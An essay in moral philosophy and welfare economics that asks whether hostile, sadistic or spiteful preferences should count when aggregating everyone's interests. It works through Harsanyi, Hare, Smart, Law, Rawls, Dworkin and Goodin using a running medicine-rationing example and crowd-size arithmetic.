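# Whether People Who Wish Harm on Others Should Count in a Decision, and How to Weigh Everyone It Affects

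## What it means to count someone in a decision

Many decisions help some people and leave others worse off, and moral philosophers and economists have several theories of how to take everyone into account. Utilitarians add up how well each person fares and choose the option with the highest total. Rights theorists hold that each person has protections that no total can override. Contractualists look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and desert theorists hold that people should get what their conduct merits. All of these theories face a difficulty when one of the people affected wants someone else to suffer. A person who wants this for its own sake has a *hostile preference*. The theories disagree about whether such a preference deserves any weight and whether the person who has it keeps his ordinary claim to help.

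Suppose Ana has one dose of a medicine and two people need it. Without it, Boris will lose a leg and Carl will lose a finger. Boris also hopes that Ana's house burns down. He has done nothing to make this happen, and giving him the medicine would not affect the house.

Four questions are easily confused here. Does Boris have *standing*, meaning that Ana must consider his interests at all? How much does his leg weigh against Carl's finger? How much does his hope weigh, if anything? And how much *influence* should he have over the rule Ana follows? Almost any combination of answers is possible. Ana could give Boris full standing, count his leg the same as anyone else's, ignore his hope, and still think he should have a vote on how the town rations medicine. Someone else might give his hope some weight but deny him the vote for fear of how he would use it.

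### Standing

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Utilitarians take this to mean that its welfare goes into the calculation of what to do. On other views, it means there are reasons to act for the being's sake that come before this calculation and may clash with it, and anyone who ignores those reasons wrongs the being.

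On either reading, standing is different from having a strong claim. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both think that death is much less bad for most animals than for an ordinary adult human, and that the reason to save the human is therefore much stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the difference in benefit could explain this by itself, even if the human and the animal had the same status. Likewise, if Ana should treat Boris, it is because a leg is worth more than a finger, and Boris need not matter more than Carl.

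A person can also keep his moral standing when one of his wishes is given no weight. Pleasure is a good reason to choose a hobby, but on the usual non-utilitarian account of full moral status, the pleasure someone would get from killing a person does not count at all as a reason to do it. That account does not remove the would-be killer's own protections.

Economists who do cost-benefit analysis use the word "standing" more loosely. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, list several ways to give someone standing: let him take part in the decision, count his preferences, count his welfare if he cannot express preferences, or have others represent him. They name criminals among the hard cases. Letting Boris take part would give him influence. Counting his welfare would mean considering his leg, while counting his preferences would mean considering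 the house as well. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, separate the question of who has standing from the question of which of their preferences do. Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, raises the second question about criminal activity. The separation seems right, because a burglar can have standing in a study of street lighting, since he too might trip in the dark, without his lost takings being counted as a cost.

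### The weighted sum

The simplest way to combine everyone's interests is a weighted sum:

W(x) = w1·u1(x) + w2·u2(x) + ... + wn·un(x)

Here x is an outcome Ana could bring about, such as "Boris gets the dose". The people with standing are numbered 1 to n. For person i, ui(x) measures how well x turns out for him, and wi is the weight by which Ana multiplies ui(x). W(x) is the sum of these products, and the rule is to choose the outcome with the largest W(x).

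Suppose losing a leg is a harm of 100, losing a finger is a harm of 5, and everyone's weight is 1. If Boris gets the dose, Carl loses a finger and W is −5. If Carl gets it, Boris loses a leg and W is −100. Ana would have to cut Boris's weight below one twentieth for the dose to go to Carl.

The formula assigns a weight to each person, not to each wish. If Ana lowers Boris's w because she thinks his hope deserves nothing, she also gives less weight to his leg. To discount only the hope, she has to change what goes into u. Influence is not part of the formula, so an infant can have full weight without a vote, and Boris could hold a veto over Ana's rule while his weight stayed at 1.

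### Welfare or satisfied preferences

How Boris's hope counts depends more on what u measures than on the weights. If u measures welfare, meaning how well his own life goes, a fire at Ana's house does not in itself raise u for Boris. But he might be pleased to hear about the fire, and on the hedonist view, which identifies welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain, that pleasure is a gain and goes into the sum. If u measures how far his preferences are satisfied, the fire raises it whether or not he hears about it, because he wants the fire.

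The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, defends the preference view by arguing that people want real success and real love, and would not settle for a convincing illusion. He also observes that pleasure often depends on a prior desire. A fan, for example, enjoys his team's victory because he wanted the team to win. Presumably Boris would enjoy the fire for a similar reason. So if we counted pleasure instead of preferences, Boris's hope would still affect the decision, though it may count for more or less.

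Harsanyi would count only *informed* preferences, the ones a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for a drug that doesn't treat it, but his informed preference is for the drug that works. If Boris hates Ana because he wrongly believes that she reported him to the police, his hope may not be an informed preference. If he has the facts right and still wants the fire, it is one, and Harsanyi needs a separate rule to exclude external preferences, those about other people's lives, from the social sum.

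Kreitner, in *Anti-preferences*, describes a gap between what people choose and what they prefer, and another between what they prefer and their welfare. He urges extreme caution about satisfying preferences where either gap exists. Boris's hope falls in the second gap. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise a similar worry about AI systems built to satisfy everyone's combined preferences. Economists often avoid the issue by assuming that people care only about themselves, so hostile preferences never appear in the data. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare*, wants them to use the private and social preferences that people actually have, which would seem to include Boris's hope as well as people's kindness.

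None of this changes who gets the dose. Whether the house burns doesn't depend on that choice, so Boris's hope adds the same amount to both totals and cancels, even at full weight. His hope can matter only when Ana's options affect what happens to the house. Suppose she is deciding whether to clear the dry brush around it. If she doesn't, a fire is certain, which would be 60 worse for her, and having his hope satisfied is worth 10 to Boris. On the preference reading, the fire then comes to −50 instead of −60. If seven people had the same hope, it would come to +10, and leaving the brush would have the higher total.

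All these figures assume that a unit for Boris is as large as a unit for Carl or Ana. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* sets out a framework in which the numbers must support comparisons between people, so that if ui(x) is greater than uj(y), person i is better off in outcome x than person j is in outcome y. To make such comparisons, Harsanyi suggests imagining being in each person's position *with that person's attitudes* and asking which position one would prefer, setting one's own attitudes aside as far as possible. So Ana has to imagine losing a leg as Boris and losing a finger as Carl. Harsanyi admits that nobody gets rid of bias completely, but he thinks people come close enough for the exercise to be worthwhile.

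### Harsanyi's theorem, and the weights it leaves open

Why add at all, instead of looking only at whoever is worst off? The best-known argument is a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. It concerns prospects, which are options with uncertain results, and it has three premises, which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states as follows:

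- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for him obeys expected utility theory. Roughly, the ranking is complete and consistent, and mixing the same extra chance into two prospects never reverses their order.
- The overall moral ranking obeys the same theory.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall; if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

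It follows that there is a utility scale for each person such that the overall ranking goes by the sum of everyone's expected utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why using an example with two people and some fruit, and the same steps work for Boris and Carl. On a scale where losing the leg is 0 and full health is 1, a partial cure is worth b to Boris, which means that it is exactly as good for him as a gamble with probability b of full health and probability 1 − b of losing the leg. On a scale where losing a finger is 0 and full health is 1, the partial cure is worth c to Carl. On the moral scale, 0 is neither man treated and 1 is both in full health. The moral value of full health for Boris with Carl untreated is wB, and the moral value of full health for Carl with Boris untreated is wC.

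One coin toss gives the partial cure either to both men or to neither. Another gives it either to Boris alone or to Carl alone. Each man has a half chance of the cure under either toss, so the tosses are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall. Giving the cure to Boris alone is as good as giving him a chance b of full health while Carl goes untreated either way, so its moral value is b·wB. Likewise, the moral value of giving it to Carl alone is c·wC. If X is the moral value of giving it to both, the first toss has value ½X and the second has value ½(b·wB + c·wC). Since these are equal, X = b·wB + c·wC.

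That is a weighted sum, and the proof barely constrains the weights. Setting b and c to 1 shows that the weights add up to 1, and the third premise makes both positive. They could be a half each, or 0.95 and 0.05. If a leg really is worth twenty fingers, an impartial Ana would use roughly the second pair, even though it looks like favouritism, because Boris's scale covers a leg and Carl's only a finger. Mononen points out more generally, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, that nobody can separate a person's weight in this theorem from his utility scale, since multiplying Boris's utilities by ten and dividing his weight by ten leaves the sum unchanged.

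Greaves accepts that the theorem therefore supports at most *weighted* utilitarianism. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes that differ only in who has which level of well-being are equally good. Harsanyi thought equal weights followed from asking what a rational person would choose with an equal chance of being anyone. Ben_West (2020) remarks, in a reply to readers of *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, that the theorem gives little guidance on whom to include. Ana cannot use it to decide whether Boris has standing, or whether his hope belongs in his u.

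In a long dispute over the theorem, the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that its utilities might not measure well-being at all. If utility were the square root of well-being, two people at 5 each would have a total utility of about 4.5, while one at 10 and one at 0 would have about 3.2, though total well-being is the same in both cases. Adding up utilities would then give priority to people who are badly off, which utilitarianism does not do. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give it one.

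Hostile preferences can violate an assumption of the proof above, which varies Boris's fortunes while holding Carl's fixed. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on an assumption of this kind for decades before stating it. The theorem holds without it, but the weights may not be unique. In the extreme case, Boris cares only about Ana's ruin, so his utility is always minus hers. Then wA·uA + wB·uB = (wA − wB)·uA, and weights of 2 for Ana and 1 for Boris rank outcomes exactly as weights of 3 and 2 do. If Boris has the larger weight, the best outcome is whichever is worst for Ana.

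### Where wishes to harm come from

Boris could want the fire for different reasons, and only some of them make his wish hostile in the strict sense. A useful test is whether he would still want the fire if he could have everything else he wants without it.

| Source | Why Boris wants the fire | Would he still want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | He wants Ana to suffer and would enjoy it | Yes |
| Envy or spite | Her house is better than his | Envy might end if he got as good a house; spite would not |
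| Retribution | He thinks she wronged him and deserves it | Yes, unless he only wants to deter her |
| Doctrine | His creed condemns people like her | Yes, if the creed values their suffering; no, if the fire is supposed to save souls |
| Competition | He wants to buy her land cheaply | No |
| Self-defence | She keeps weapons there to use against him | No |

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* makes much the same distinction. It defines a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. The definition covers vengefulness and spite towards particular groups, but not punishment that serves only to enforce a norm.

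Real cases often fit several rows of the table. For example, *Understanding Sadism*, an online essay, classes the public tortures of medieval Europe and ancient Rome as tribal or retributive sadism. A comment on another online essay, *What is malevolence*, suggests that fanatical ideologies and bad incentives may do more harm overall than cruel personalities. If so, much of the harm people do to each other involves no hostile preference.

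The desire for status is harder to classify. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes a finding by Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues that people near the bottom of the income distribution oppose redistribution because those below might catch up with them. They want somebody to stay poorer than they are, but they would presumably be just as happy to move up themselves, so under the test this is competition for rank rather than hostility.

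Motives can also change. Harsanyi describes how people come to value something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means. For example, an engineering student may take up mathematics because it is useful and end up loving it. Similarly, in a feud, Boris might begin by wanting Ana's land and end up wanting her ruined.

### Wish, intention, threat and attempt

Harsanyi distinguishes how intensely a person feels a desire, whether he would choose to have it satisfied, and whether he actually tries to satisfy it. His example is a smoker who sincerely prefers to quit but keeps smoking. Similarly, Boris may feel a rush of hatred whenever he walks past Ana's house but choose not to set fire to it, even when he has a match in his hand.

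An *intention* is a settled plan to act. A *threat* is an announcement that he will act unless Ana does something. An *attempt* is a step he actually takes towards starting the fire. Neither a threat nor an attempt requires hostility. An extortionist may much prefer to be paid and never start the fire, and a man might burn down a neighbour's house to hide a theft.

A wish that Boris will never act on doesn't change the risk of fire. An intention raises that risk, and the added risk counts in the sum as a harm to Ana, whatever she decides about the weight of Boris's hostility. On the earlier figures, even if treating Boris made the fire certain, the loss would be 65 (Carl's finger and Ana's house), against 100 for treating Carl, so Boris would still get the dose. The answer would probably be different if someone were asleep in the house. A threat puts pressure on Ana's choice, which gives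 Boris influence that his weight in the sum does not. An attempt may also make him *liable*, meaning that he has lost, through his own conduct, the right not to be harmed in a particular way. It is much less clear that merely hoping for a fire could make him liable.

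## The case for counting hostile wishes like any others

If Ana's house burns down by accident and Boris enjoys the news, one person in town is happier than he would otherwise have been. Some utilitarians think this is good as far as it goes, and that Boris's enjoyment counts just as much as if he had got it from a football match. Their argument has three premises:

- Satisfaction is good for whoever has it.
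- Equal satisfactions count equally, whoever has them.
- The source of a satisfaction does not change its size.

Together with the rule of choosing the largest total, these premises seem to imply that hostile satisfactions count in full. But the premise about sources is too weak for the argument. Hardly anyone doubts that a cruel pleasure can be as intense as an innocent one. The argument also requires that pleasures of the same size have the same *value*, and most critics object to that claim.

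Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, accepted the stronger claim. In *A Table of the Springs of Action*, he holds that every sort of pleasure is good taken by itself, leaving aside any greater pleasure it prevents and any greater pain it causes. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he applies this to malice, envy and cruelty. The pleasure a man takes in his enemy's pain may be faint and short, and it is bound to be "impure", meaning that it tends to bring pain after it. But until the bad consequences arrive, it is "as good as any other that is not more intense". Bentham says this while arguing that no motive is always bad. His notes to the same book give the example of people who prosecute criminals. He thinks most of them act from ill will or for money, and very few from public spirit alone, but that their prosecutions nearly always do good.

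### Pleasure without a victim

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1973) tries to judge sadistic pleasure apart from the harm that usually comes with it. He imagines a universe with a single conscious being, who is delighted by the false belief that others are in terrible pain. He compares it with an empty universe and with one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it. G. E. Moore had argued that some pleasures are bad in themselves. Smart disagrees and prefers the universe with the deluded sadist, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody to hurt.

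Smart admits that the case is repugnant and compares the feeling to a conditioned dislike. If a child got an electric shock every time he tasted cheese, he would come to hate the taste. Smart thinks we have learned to hate sadism in the same way, because sadists in our universe always do harm, and that we confuse disliking its effects with disliking sadism itself. This may explain the dislike, but it doesn't show that the dislike is a mistake, since someone who thinks cruelty is bad in itself would also expect people to recoil from it. Smart does not press the point, and he thinks the disagreement makes no practical difference because every actual case offers enough other reasons to abhor sadism.

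Law (2008), in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, uses an example that includes a victim. Two hardened sadists are near a public torture. One watches and enjoys it, and the other walks past without noticing. Law asks which of them is worse off. It seems to be the one who missed it, since he has the same character but didn't get the enjoyment. So sadistic pleasure does benefit the sadist.

Geoffrey Scarre had denied this. He argued that well-being requires self-respect, that self-respect requires respect for others, and that sadists lack respect for others and therefore lack self-respect. Law answers with the example of a racist who is honest in business and good to his family, and who may have plenty of self-respect. Perhaps he would have a deeper kind if he respected everyone, but it doesn't follow that he gets nothing out of his cruelty. It is hard to see how Scarre could reply without making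 self-respect mean something close to virtue.

Law, however, does not favor the utilitarian conclusion. He describes a superhero who inflicts only as much suffering on criminals as he must, but enjoys it, and compares this with a world where the superhero does the same things without enjoying them. If the enjoyment is good for the superhero, utilitarians have to prefer the world where he is sadistic, which Law finds counter-intuitive.

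### Hare's fanatic

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare approached the problem through preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that anyone who says "I ought to do this to him" also accepts the same treatment for himself in any situation of the same kind. Suppose A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law lets creditors jail their debtors. B may want to jail A, but if he says he *ought* to, he has to accept that C should jail him, which he presumably doesn't want.

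This argument works only on people who care more about their own interests than about the principle in question. In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, Hare (1963) considers people who trample on others' interests in pursuit of an ideal. His main example is fascism. A committed Nazi might say that all Jews should die and sincerely add that he should die too if he turned out to be Jewish. Hare called such a person a fanatic and conceded at the time that the argument could not sway him.

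Hare later changed the argument. In the new version, an ideal is one more preference, weighted by how many people share it and how intensely. Properly imagining being the victim means taking on the victim's wish to live as if it were one's own. The Nazi then has to weigh his ideal against the wishes of everyone he would kill, which would almost certainly outweigh it. An encyclopedia entry, *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)*, remarks that Hare "invents a conceptual truth to dispose of the fanatic".

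Hare counts the fanatic's hostile ideal and expects it to be outweighed, but his argument works only against fanatics whose preferences are weaker than those of their victims. He thought it possible, though improbable, that someone would really rather go to prison than see debtors treated leniently. If that preference were strong enough, or if enough people had a milder version of it, the total would favour jailing debtors.

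Bentham gives some reason to doubt that expectation. He argues that a vengeful man quarrels with only a few people and may never be so angry again, whereas fanaticism "never sleeps". Hare also left unresolved whether preferences about other people's lives belong in the sum at all, and Harsanyi replied that they don't.

### How many onlookers it takes

Justice with Michael Sandel's *Thrown To The Lions* (2011), a discussion page from a Harvard course, asks whether a utilitarian could condemn the Romans for throwing Christians to lions if enough spectators loved it. Suppose the victim loses 100 and each of n onlookers gains 1. Then

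W = n − 100

If the victim loses 100 and each onlooker gains 1, the gains and the loss cancel with 100 onlookers. With 101, the total is +1, and a utilitarian who has counted every effect should let the show go ahead. In general, if the victim loses L and each of n onlookers gains g, allowing the harm produces the higher total whenever n is greater than L/g. A greater loss raises the number of onlookers needed, but some number is always enough.

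On a rough estimate, a victim with forty years left to live loses about 230,000 waking hours. If those hours would have been as pleasant, hour for hour, as a spectator's four hours at the games, his death removes as much pleasure as about 58,000 spectators gain. The Colosseum held perhaps 50,000. The killing is therefore wrong on this estimate, but by an uncomfortably small margin, and a film of it with 100,000 viewers would reverse the answer. The estimate leaves out the victim's pain. It also counts all of the spectators' enjoyment as a gain, though they might have liked a chariot race nearly as much. If the race would have been nine tenths as enjoyable, it would take more than half a million spectators to outweigh the victim's loss.

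Law objects to counting an attacker's pleasure at all, even if there is only one attacker and even if the total never comes close to favouring the crime. He thinks large crowds only make this problem easier to see. In his example of a gang rape, the utilitarian counts each extra attacker's pleasure in the crime's favour, although most people think more attackers make it worse.

### Replies that depend on the facts

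Utilitarians usually reply that victims lose far more than sadists gain. Bentham relies on this premise when he discusses punishment. Punishing an offender can gratify his victim's ill will, and Bentham counts that as a benefit if it requires no extra punishment. But he would never punish anyone for that reason alone, because he believes the pleasure never equals the pain. That is plausible for one victim and one enemy, but if each person in a crowd gains something, a large enough crowd could gain more than the victim loses. Even a single sadist could gain more if he had an extraordinary capacity for pleasure.

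Side effects are a better reply because they can grow with the crowd. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, considers a rapist who wants everyone to be free to rape. Ng rules this out if the victims, and the people frightened of becoming victims, lose more in total than the rapists gain. Similarly, if each onlooker in the earlier example also loses 2 through fear of being next, every new onlooker lowers the total, and no crowd is large enough to justify the harm. But people don't fear being next if the victims all come from a minority they don't belong to, and persecutors often choose their victims this way.

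Another possible side effect is the sadist's own remorse. Sadists may be like addicts, who feel a short thrill and then a long period of self-disgust. Law doubts that this is true of all sadists. Even if it were, it would be strange to think torture wrong only because torturers happen to hate themselves afterwards.

A third reply appeals to rules. If officials could sacrifice someone whenever the crowd's pleasure seemed large enough, they would often misjudge the total, and everyone would live in fear of them. A flat prohibition probably does more good. Ng even thinks people should treat some rights as sacred in practice because doing so promotes general welfare. But the value of the prohibition depends on how often officials make mistakes and how much people mind when someone breaks it. If officials were reliable, the crowds huge and the victims friendless, a rule with an exception might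 produce more welfare than a flat prohibition.

So all these replies rest on facts that could have been otherwise. Smart would not mind, since we have to act in the universe we have. Ng would find it harder to say this, because when he argues against rights that don't depend on welfare, he insists that an ultimate moral principle must hold in every conceivable case, however unlikely. In his own counterexample, the Devil offers everyone on Earth ten more years of life in exchange for sterility. By that standard, he can't dismiss the case of a very large Colosseum for being unlikely.

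### Wishes that come true unnoticed

Smart's deluded sadist feels pleasure but doesn't get what he wants, because he wants other people to suffer and there are no other people. The reverse case is a man who wants a certain prisoner to suffer and never learns that the prisoner does. A hedonist would say the man has gained nothing, but on the preference view he has gained, and the stronger his wish, the greater the gain.

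Hedonists can also respond to the Colosseum case by proposing to deceive the crowd. A perfectly convincing fake would give the crowd the same pleasure, and nobody would die. But if the crowd wants a real death, this response does not help someone who counts satisfied preferences.

The factual replies are weaker here too. A spectator has to turn up and watch, and he can enjoy only so much in an afternoon, but a wish has no such limits. A million people on different continents could all want the prisoner hurt, rarely think about him, and still outweigh him. Their lives would feel exactly the same whether he was hurt or not, so it is difficult to say what they gain from his pain.

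Still, there is a serious reason to count wishes that come true without the wisher noticing. Suppose a dying woman wants her savings to go to a clinic in a country she has never visited. If her brother instead spends the money on treats he knows she would enjoy, he is overriding her, even if he means well. The preference view appeals to people partly because, under it, a helper takes others' aims as they are, which makes it awkward to exclude the hostile ones. The wishes about the clinic and the prisoner both concern someone else's life, so the helper needs a standard of her own to accept one and refuse the other. It seems better for her to admit this than to let the prisoner suffer for people who will never notice.

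Ng avoids the problem by counting welfare, which he defines as happiness, instead of preferences. In his formula, a person's preferences follow u = w + a·v, where w is his own welfare, v is the total welfare of everyone else, and a measures how much he cares about them. If the social sum already includes everyone's welfare, adding his concern for others counts their welfare again. Ng has kind people in mind, so his a is positive, but the same formula shows what malice would do. Suppose each of n people has a = −0.01 towards one victim, whose own welfare is v. In the sum of everyone's preferences, the victim's welfare then appears as

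v − 0.01·n·v = (1 − n/100)·v

Each enemy cancels a hundredth of the victim's weight. With 101 enemies, the multiplier is −0.01, so a loss of 100 to the victim counts as a gain of 1. If Ana counts only welfare, the victim keeps his full weight and the unnoticed wishes don't count, but any pleasure his enemies take in his suffering still does.

### What welfarists say about malicious pleasure

Ng's position is a form of *welfarism*, the view that how good an outcome is depends only on how well individuals fare in it. Bramble's *Welfarism* distinguishes pure welfarists, who think only people's levels of well-being matter, from impure welfarists, who also consider other facts about well-being, such as what kind it is or how evenly it is distributed.

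Impure welfarists can therefore accept that malicious pleasure is good for the person who feels it but deny that it makes the world better, and some might say it makes the world worse. The drawback is that they may prefer an outcome that is better for nobody. In Law's example, they could prefer the world where the superhero takes no pleasure in his work, although he is less happy there and the criminals suffer just as much. Bramble reports the complaint that this is a kind of fetishism, because it puts a value above the people it was meant to benefit. That complaint seems weaker against someone who gives the superhero's pleasure no value than against someone who would take it away from him.

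Pure welfarists have two main replies. Irwin Goldstein holds that malicious pleasure is good, and that the badness we sense is in the character of the person who feels the pleasure. Fred Feldman suggests instead that how good a pleasure is for someone may depend on what he enjoys, so enjoying something ugly or bestial might do him less good. Law points out that Feldman shows only that this form of hedonism is possible and gives little reason to believe it.

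Goldstein's reply leaves the number of onlookers needed at 101. If malicious pleasure has a tenth of the value of other pleasure, the number rises to 1,001. The size of the crowd stops mattering only if malicious pleasure has zero or negative value.

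## The case for leaving hostile wishes out of the sum

A utilitarian who wants to protect a victim from a crowd of any size needs a reason to give malice no weight. Harsanyi thought that utilitarians already have one. In an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he argues that all our moral duties to other people rest on goodwill and human sympathy. Ana's goodwill towards Boris can oblige her to treat his leg, but it cannot oblige her to help him hurt somebody else out of sheer malice.

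Harsanyi therefore leaves sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the social sum, even when the person who has them is well informed and thinking clearly. Boris stays in the moral community, though "not with his whole personality", because his hatred of Ana has no claim to be counted.

### What goodwill can require

Smart could accept most of this. Ana has goodwill towards the victim as well as Boris, which may be enough to explain why she shouldn't help Boris hurt anyone. Harsanyi needs the stronger claim that Boris's malice gives her no reason to help him, not even a weak reason that the victim's interests outweigh. Someone with a vindictive brother might be a little glad to see him happy, even about a rival's bankruptcy, but she probably wouldn't think his happiness was a reason to cause it. This suggests that Harsanyi is right, but his claim is a moral judgement about malice, which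 doesn't follow from the idea of goodwill alone.

Sen and Williams make much the same complaint. They think Harsanyi's exclusion is simply a moral one, and that no formal test would pick out the preferences he wants to remove. He presumably doesn't mean to exclude every wish that frustrates somebody else, because that would exclude the wish to win a race. If he excludes wishes directed against other people's preferences, he must also exclude his own objection to envy. Harsanyi was aware of this problem. He mentions that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, and regrets that Nelson gave no clear criterion for telling them apart.

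Leaving hostile wishes out is also in tension with Harsanyi's equal-chance argument for equal weights. If Ana had an equal chance of being anyone in the Colosseum, she would almost certainly be a spectator, and she would want the spectators' pleasure to count. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), the law professor Howard Chang replies to the philosopher Eric Rakowski's objection that utilitarians give up their motivating idea when they exclude preferences about other people. Chang agrees that they do if the idea is a self-interested choice made without knowing who one will be. He would start instead from an ideal observer with equal concern and respect for everyone, who could refuse to count contempt. This starting point allows the exclusion, but Harsanyi then has to rely on sympathy instead of the equal chance.

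Harsanyi thought the exclusion was necessary because he did not share Hare's confidence that victims would always outweigh fanatics. In *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988), he replied that with enough Nazis for each Jew, a utilitarian who counted every preference would have to conclude that killing all the Jews maximised utility. Chang adds that the problem also arises in less extreme cases. When the ordinary costs and benefits of an immigration rule or a trade barrier are nearly equal, xenophobia could easily decide the outcome.

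### Enjoyment that depends on injustice

The political philosopher John Rawls openly starts from a moral theory. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it, and he argues that they would choose equal basic liberties. These principles come first and limit which satisfactions have any value. Someone who enjoys seeing others with less liberty therefore has no claim to that enjoyment, because it requires society to break a principle he would have agreed to himself. Chang notes that Rawls similarly gives no weight to people's abhorrence of certain religious and sexual practices when assessing others' conduct from the standpoint of justice.

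On this view, whether a wish counts depends on what it would take to satisfy it. If the town refused to send a fire engine to Ana's house because her neighbours hated her, it would treat her unjustly, and the neighbours' enjoyment would count for nothing. If lightning burned the house down before anyone could help, nobody would have acted unjustly, and Rawls's argument does not seem to show that Boris's pleasure would be worthless. Boris would still have no claim that anyone should cause such a fire.

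Rawls openly defends a theory of rights, so he can't be accused of relying on one without saying so. But a utilitarian can't simply borrow his answer, because Rawls uses principles of justice to decide which welfare matters, while utilitarians want to use welfare to work out which rights people should have.

### Who gets counted twice

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin looks for a reason that utilitarians could accept on their own terms. He distinguishes a *personal* preference, for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, from an *external* preference, about what other people get. He argues that utilitarianism appeals to people because it treats everyone's wishes equally. But if external preferences count, a person's chances of getting what he wants also depend on how much others like or respect him, which Dworkin calls a form of double counting.

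Kind wishes can have this effect as easily as hostile ones. Suppose Carl has twenty friends, and each would get a satisfaction of 5 from seeing him keep his finger. Treating Carl then prevents a harm of 5 and satisfies wishes worth 100, for a total of 105. Saving Boris's leg is worth 100, so Boris loses his leg because the wishes of Carl's friends are counted.

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected to the charge of double counting. Carl has one finger and each friend has one wish, so nobody gets two votes. Ignoring the friends' wishes would be *under*counting and would deny them equal concern. Chang thinks Dworkin's phrase begs the question, because counting external preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it.

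Hart's reply doesn't answer Ng's objection that the sum counts Carl's *welfare* twice. Ng would leave out the friends' concern for Carl but include any sadness they feel, so if each of the twenty would suffer a sadness of 5, Carl still gets the dose. The same argument excludes Boris's hope without relying on a theory of rights.

Dworkin's fuller argument concerns political beliefs. A Nazi may want Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences count equally, so they must think the Nazi's theory is false, and Dworkin infers that they cannot stay neutral about a preference based on it. Chang doubts that this is a contradiction. A utilitarian can argue against a false theory and still count its believers' wishes, although this would awkwardly mean sacrificing some people to opinions the utilitarian is trying to defeat.

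The argument also excludes the wrong preferences. It would exclude the political wishes of someone who believes in Rawls's theory, which is much more attractive than Nazism. But it would not exclude Boris's hope if he simply hates Ana, since he would have no theory for a utilitarian to disagree with. Chang suggests a broader reason for excluding external preferences, which is that they let partiality into a procedure that is supposed to be impartial. That reason applies to Boris, but also to Carl's friends and to a mother who hopes her daughter will recover.

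Harsanyi at first removed only antisocial preferences from the sum and kept people's affection for family and friends. By 1988 he had accepted Dworkin's view that all external preferences should go. The daughter would still count in her own right, so her mother's love would rarely need to be counted as well. The dying woman who wants her savings to go to a distant clinic is a harder case for this view. The clinic's patients would count, but her wish to help them would not, and many people would feel that this leaves out something important about her.

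### Filtering preferences before a decision

Governments usually protect people from nasty preferences by giving them rights. A right to free speech, for example, prevents a majority from silencing someone, however much it wants to. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) calls this an *output filter* because it blocks certain results. An *input filter* works earlier, by excluding certain preferences from consideration. Goodin prefers input filters because a government that weighs its citizens' contempt for a minority already disrespects that minority, even if a right stops the government from acting on the contempt.

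Goodin tries to justify filtering out hostile wishes, where he can, by appealing to the person's own preferences. If Boris wishes he didn't hate Ana, ignoring his hatred respects what he wants on reflection. Boris might also agree to have his hostile wishes ignored if everyone ignores hostile wishes about him. Goodin even argues that sadists have a reason of their own to want public policy to uphold human dignity, because humiliating a man is more satisfying than kicking a dog only if society recognises the man's greater dignity.

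This last argument is ingenious, but it works only on a sadist who cares about humiliation, not on one who simply enjoys pain. The other arguments would not move a man who is proud of his hatred and belongs to a majority that never needs tolerance from the people it hates. Goodin admits that people may want to exclude more preferences than these arguments can justify, and that they would then have to appeal to ideals. He also borrows Harsanyi's argument that anyone who adds up preferences out of sympathy has a reason to leave out the cruel ones. So in the worst cases, the filter still depends on the same moral judgement about malice.

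Goodin makes a modest practical proposal. Legislatures already ban certain insults in debate, and he would extend the ban to insults against groups of citizens, including racist justifications for laws. The wider ban may protect people's self-respect, which is Goodin's main aim, but it would affect debate more than decisions, because legislators could still vote exactly as their constituents wished.

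### Separating mixed motives

Suppose a town votes on building a road through Ana's house, and Boris votes in favour. He may want a shorter drive to work, or he may want Ana gone. If he wants both, his ballot doesn't show how much each reason matters to him. Dworkin's example is a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant may favour segregation because it improves his chances of a place, because he has contempt for black people, or both. Dworkin concludes that a democracy can't filter out external preferences directly, so it should give people rights that block the kinds of decision in which those preferences are likely to be decisive.

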